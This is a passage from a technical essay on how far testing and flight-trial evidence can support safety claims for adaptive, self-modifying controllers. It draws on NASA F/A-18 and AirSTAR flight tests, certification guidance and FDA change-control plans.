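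With b at one in a billion per hour and ε at one in 10 billion, reaching 95% confidence takes:

| Confidence before testing | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 billion |
| 80% | 1.7 billion |
| 90% | 830 million |
| 94% | 210 million |
| 95% | None |

Even with prior evidence, therefore, testing is still inadequate at this level. Either it requires more hours than is feasible, or the claim rests almost entirely on what the engineers believed beforehand.

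The method is more useful for modest claims about the near future. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a system contains no fault that could make it fail, and assume the worst about the other 10%. Before any testing, the chance of a failure in the next million hours could be as high as 10%. After a million failure-free hours, it is at most 2.6% for the next million hours and 0.4% for the next 100,000. An operator could therefore expand a fleet in steps, using the failure-free hours from each step to justify the next. But the 90% confidence applies to one design, so after a modification the engineers need a reason to be as confident in the new one.

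### When trials before a change still count

Suppose a system modifies itself every 100 hours and runs for 3,000 hours without a failure. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% per hour on the average failure rate of the thirty versions. But the latest version has run for only 100 hours, so its own bound is 3% per hour, and the next version has not run yet.

If the process that produces the changes stays the same, engineers can count versions instead of hours. Thirty versions that each run for 100 hours without a failure suggest that at most about 10% of versions fail within their first 100 hours. This helps estimate the risk of the next version, but the risk accumulates with each update, as it does for an acceptance gate.

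If a controller's adaptive law is itself fixed, engineers can treat the controller as one unchanging system whose parameters are part of its state, and can therefore add up its operating hours. But those hours cover only the parameter histories that occurred. A thousand 30-second runs of the drifting tank, each starting from the original gain, would all succeed without revealing the instability that develops later.

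Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, sort adaptations into four types by how much engineers can establish before operation. They devised the types for finding hazards, but the types also suggest when earlier trials still count:

| Type of adaptation | Changes the system may make | Value of earlier trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changes that do not affect safety-critical functions | They still count for those functions |
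| I | Options from a fixed list, each shown at design time to be safe in all conditions | They still count towards the property shown for the whole list |
| II | Options from a fixed list, each safe only in certain conditions, which the system checks first | They count where the conditions match, if the check is reliable |
| III | Options that nobody could list or show to be safe in advance | They count only for parts that did not change |

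The multicopter controller that learns within a verified library of gains is close to type I. Diemert and Weber also want the hazard analysis to include the software that makes the changes, because it can fail too. In a type I system, for example, a fault might cause that software to select a setting outside the list.

The last row allows for evidence about an unchanged monitor and backup controller. One example is the X-62A, the modified F-16 that flew the Guardrails tests. According to The Air Current, engineers upgraded its hardware and software in 2022 so that it could run machine-learning models, but left its "safety trips" unchanged. This monitoring system dates from the late 1990s and checks more than 200 limits.

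The relevant count for such a monitor is the number of times it had to act. If it acted correctly all 300 times, its failure rate is at most 1% per demand. With an old controller that needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours, this allows up to one unprotected failure in 100,000 hours. With a new controller that needs rescuing every 10 hours, the same monitor allows up to one in 1,000 hours. The new controller may also need rescuing in situations the monitor has never handled. Engineers can keep the old evidence about the monitor, but they have to measure the new controller's demands on it.

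### Adaptive control on the F/A-18

NASA has tested adaptive controllers on a modified F/A-18 fighter, the Full-scale Advanced Systems Testbed. In a programme that ended in January 2011, it investigated whether a very simple adaptive controller could pass ordinary flight qualification and still make an aircraft safer.

In *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues compared a fixed baseline controller with three adaptive additions to it. The simplest had in effect one adaptive parameter each for pitch and roll. In simulation it sometimes over-adapted until the control surfaces reached their maximum speed and the loop became unstable. The second therefore added normalisation and a term that, like leakage, restrains the parameters. The third had an extra parameter per axis for outside disturbances.

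The researchers simulated damage by changing the aerodynamic data in the baseline controller. One failure removed 80% of the aircraft's pitch damping. Another reduced its roll damping by 117%, which reversed its sign, so a roll tended to speed up instead of dying away. Pilots then tracked a target aircraft in a 2 g turn or held formation behind it.

*Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research*, by Pavlock, Larson and Less, describes tests flown only at speeds and altitudes where even a control surface moving to its stop at full speed would not overload the aircraft, and where the pilot had enough height to recover. Software disengaged the research controller automatically if the aircraft left this range, and the pilot could also disengage it by hand. A limiter also restricted how fast the research commands could change. These thresholds stayed valid as the controller adapted because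 the load limits depend on the airframe and the disengagement software did not depend on the adaptive parameters.

All three adaptive controllers reduced the tracking error after both failures, but the pilots' opinions were more mixed. On the Cooper-Harper scale, where lower is better, one pilot rated the undamaged aircraft 2 with the baseline controller. With reduced pitch damping, the second adaptive controller brought the tracking error back to about the undamaged level, but he rated it 5 and reported unwanted pitch motions. The third adaptive controller made the undamaged aircraft handle worse, with a rating of 5 for the initial capture of the target.

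The second version also produced a severe pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. During formation flight with reduced roll damping, the wingtip vortex of the aircraft in front pushed steadily on one wing. The adaptive parameter had reached the ideal value for cancelling the failure, but the resulting steady error drove it to zero and then to the opposite value, which doubled the effect of the failure. The pilot repeated the task, and Hanson and colleagues report ratings and tracking errors only from the second attempt, so those scores do not reflect the oscillation, which was the programme's most important safety finding.

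Pavlock and colleagues also report that in flight the aircraft unexpectedly bobbed in pitch while the pilots were setting up for the test manoeuvres. The simulator sessions had mostly covered the manoeuvres themselves.

NASA later used the same aircraft to test the adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket. NASA (2015) reports that the F/A-18 flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories, matching the rocket's pitch rate in both normal and extreme scenarios. In some tests, the researchers amplified a vibration of the airframe until the control loop became unstable, and the adaptive controller suppressed the vibration.

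### Nine controllers on AirSTAR

In September 2010, NASA compared nine control laws on its AirSTAR aircraft, a remotely piloted 5.5% scale model of an airliner. Cunningham, Cox and colleagues report eight flights by one pilot in *A Piloted Evaluation of Damage Accommodating Flight Control*. He flew a simulated approach to an offset runway, which his display placed 1,000 feet above the real ground. The researchers used spare control surfaces to make the aircraft first neutrally stable and then unstable in pitch and roll.

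A separate test added 5 ms of delay to the control signals every five seconds until the oscillations kept growing or the delay reached 200 ms.

| Control law | Undamaged | Neutrally stable | Unstable | Delay that caused instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite adaptive | 4 | 4 | 7 | 65 ms |
| L1 adaptive | 3 | 5 | 7 | 105 ms |
| Derivative-free adaptive | 4 | 6 | 9 | 105 ms |
| Robust (H-infinity) | 3 | 5 | 10 | 185 ms |
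| Linear optimal, with engine control | 5 | 7 | 10 | 110 ms |
| Linear optimal, with integral term | 4 | 7 | 9 | 70 ms |
| Linear optimal | 4 | 7 | 9 | 200 ms |
| Robust stability augmentation | 3 | 8 | 10 | Over 200 ms |
| Direct control, no feedback | 4 and 5 | 10 | Not flown | Not tested |

(The middle three columns are Cooper-Harper ratings. A 7 means that the pilot cannot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload, and a 10 means loss of control.)

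The adaptive controllers handled lost stability best, while three fixed ones tolerated the longest delays. A team that tested only for damage would have chosen the composite adaptive controller, which had the smallest tolerance for delay. That was mainly because of the fixed controller underneath it, the one with the integral term, which became unstable at 70 ms. Adding adaptation reduced the tolerable delay by only 5 ms, a single step of the test and far less than the reduction in Chai and colleagues' simulated booster.

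*Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, by Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky, describes the safeguards used when testing an adaptive controller on a model aircraft. A safety pilot watched the aircraft directly and could take control at any time with a switch on an ordinary radio transmitter. The control system could also revert to a simple mode without feedback, and a separate module limited structural loads. During a test, the crew could stop a manoeuvre by calling "knock it off".

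They made that call for both controllers when the aircraft became neutrally stable and began to oscillate in roll during a pitch manoeuvre, so they never attempted the corresponding roll manoeuvre with the adaptive controller. They did attempt it with the fixed controller, and the roll rate diverged. Stopping early is right for safety, but it leaves the least data about the conditions that matter most for setting a threshold.

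The recordings show two problems that bounds in the adaptive law are meant to contain. With added delay, some roll and yaw parameters appeared to drift, even though the law had a dead zone and projection. In the unstable landing task, one parameter stayed at its projection limit throughout. The pilot still preferred the adaptive controller in that task, with a rating of 7 against 9, but Gregory and colleagues conclude that it may have been adding too much gain and needed retuning.

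### How much these flights establish

Even if all ten F/A-18 research flights in the first programme count as successes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 26% per flight. For the eight AirSTAR flights, the same bound is 31%. A hundred rocket-like trajectories without a failure would give a bound of 3% per trajectory, but engineers chose those trajectories to exercise the controller, so they are not a random sample of rocket launches.

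The comparisons between controllers are also weak. Cunningham and colleagues call theirs an "initial screening study", because it has one pilot and almost no repeated measurements. The weather differed between flights, and the pilot thought wind and turbulence had worsened some of his ratings by one point. Both programmes tuned their controllers for a single flight condition.

The flights are better evidence of how problems arise than of how often they occur. One severe oscillation is enough to show that a steady disturbance can drive an adaptive parameter to a value that works against the pilot's inputs, and the recordings suggested filtering out steady signals before they reach the adaptive law. The flights also show that independent disengagement systems let researchers test controllers that would not have been safe without them. X-15-3, by contrast, relied on its pilot to disengage the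 adaptive system.

### The gap in certification

Airlines cannot use a flight controller without approval, and the usual approval process assumes engineers can state in advance what the software should do. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, wrote that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not certified any adaptive flight control system for civil airspace. Gain scheduling was widely used because at each flight condition it amounts to a fixed controller, which engineers can test in the usual way.

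Jacklin went through DO-178B, the software guidance that the FAA then treated as its standard route to approval. Of 25 topics, he judged six to be harder for adaptive systems:

- defining the performance requirements
- defining the software requirements
- planning the verification
- writing the test cases
- planning the certification
- collecting records over the software's life

The first difficulty in approving an adaptive controller is setting its requirements. Engineers can require the usual gain and phase margins for a fixed controller and check them, but there is no accepted equivalent for an adaptive one. They can therefore prove that the software implements its adaptive law exactly and still not know whether the law is good enough.

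Some developers said they could satisfy every item in DO-178B with existing methods. Jacklin agreed that they could write all the documents. But DO-178B contains no measure of whether the documents are adequate, so the FAA and its representatives have to judge that themselves, and they had no earlier approval to compare with.

Eight years later, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) reported that civil aviation still did not use adaptive systems. Their study, *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, was written for the FAA but does not represent its policy. They found it extremely difficult to say how far the newer DO-178C applies to adaptive systems in general, because the systems differ so much. They could do so for one specific controller, and worked through the guidance objective by objective. They recommended setting requirements for the whole system before any work on the software.

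The code of an adaptive law can stay fixed while its parameters change, so it is sensible to check the code separately from the aircraft's safety. Ordinary software testing can check the code, but showing that the aircraft stays safe for every value the parameters may take requires analysis and testing of the whole loop.

### Rules for systems that learn in service

More recent aviation documents focus on machine learning that stops before approval. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and treats their assurance as different problems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that developers train and then freeze. In 2025, SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, were still drafting a joint standard,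 ARP6983, that also focused on frozen models. The agencies may have gone further since, but none of these documents offered a ready way to approve a controller that retunes itself in flight.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more flexible procedure for medical devices. Under its December 2024 guidance, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application, and software may apply some of them automatically.

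Such a plan specifies in advance which changes are allowed and which tests they must pass. It resembles Diemert and Weber's type II, in which the set of changes is limited and each change is checked before it is made. The plan does not make the old version's operating record valid for the new one, and it would not cover a device that changed in an unplanned way.

### Evidence for a threshold

Engineers can apply the same discipline to a runtime threshold by recording, next to each claim, the change that would void its evidence:

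| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Change that voids it |
|---|---|---|
| The tank's loop is stable up to a delay of 0.2 s | Calculation for a gain of 7.85 | A higher gain, or a new integral term |
| The vehicle stops in time from 47.7 m | Proof for stated limits on speed, braking, reaction time and sensor error | Any of these going beyond its limit, such as an approach at 25 m/s |
| The threshold fails in at most 0.03% of emergency stops | 10,000 independent, representative stops without a collision | A new approach speed, new brakes or different road conditions |
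| The monitor acts correctly in at least 99% of cases | 300 correct actions in a row | A change to the monitor or its sensors, or a new kind of emergency |
| The backup controller can recover from the threshold | Proof or tests from the worst states in which it may take over | A slower hand-over, or a primary controller that reaches worse states |
| Every setting the learner can choose is safe | Proof for the whole library of settings | A setting outside the library, or a plant outside the proof's assumptions |
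| At most 10% of new versions fail in their first 100 hours | Thirty versions that each ran for 100 hours without a failure | A change to the process that generates or accepts new versions |
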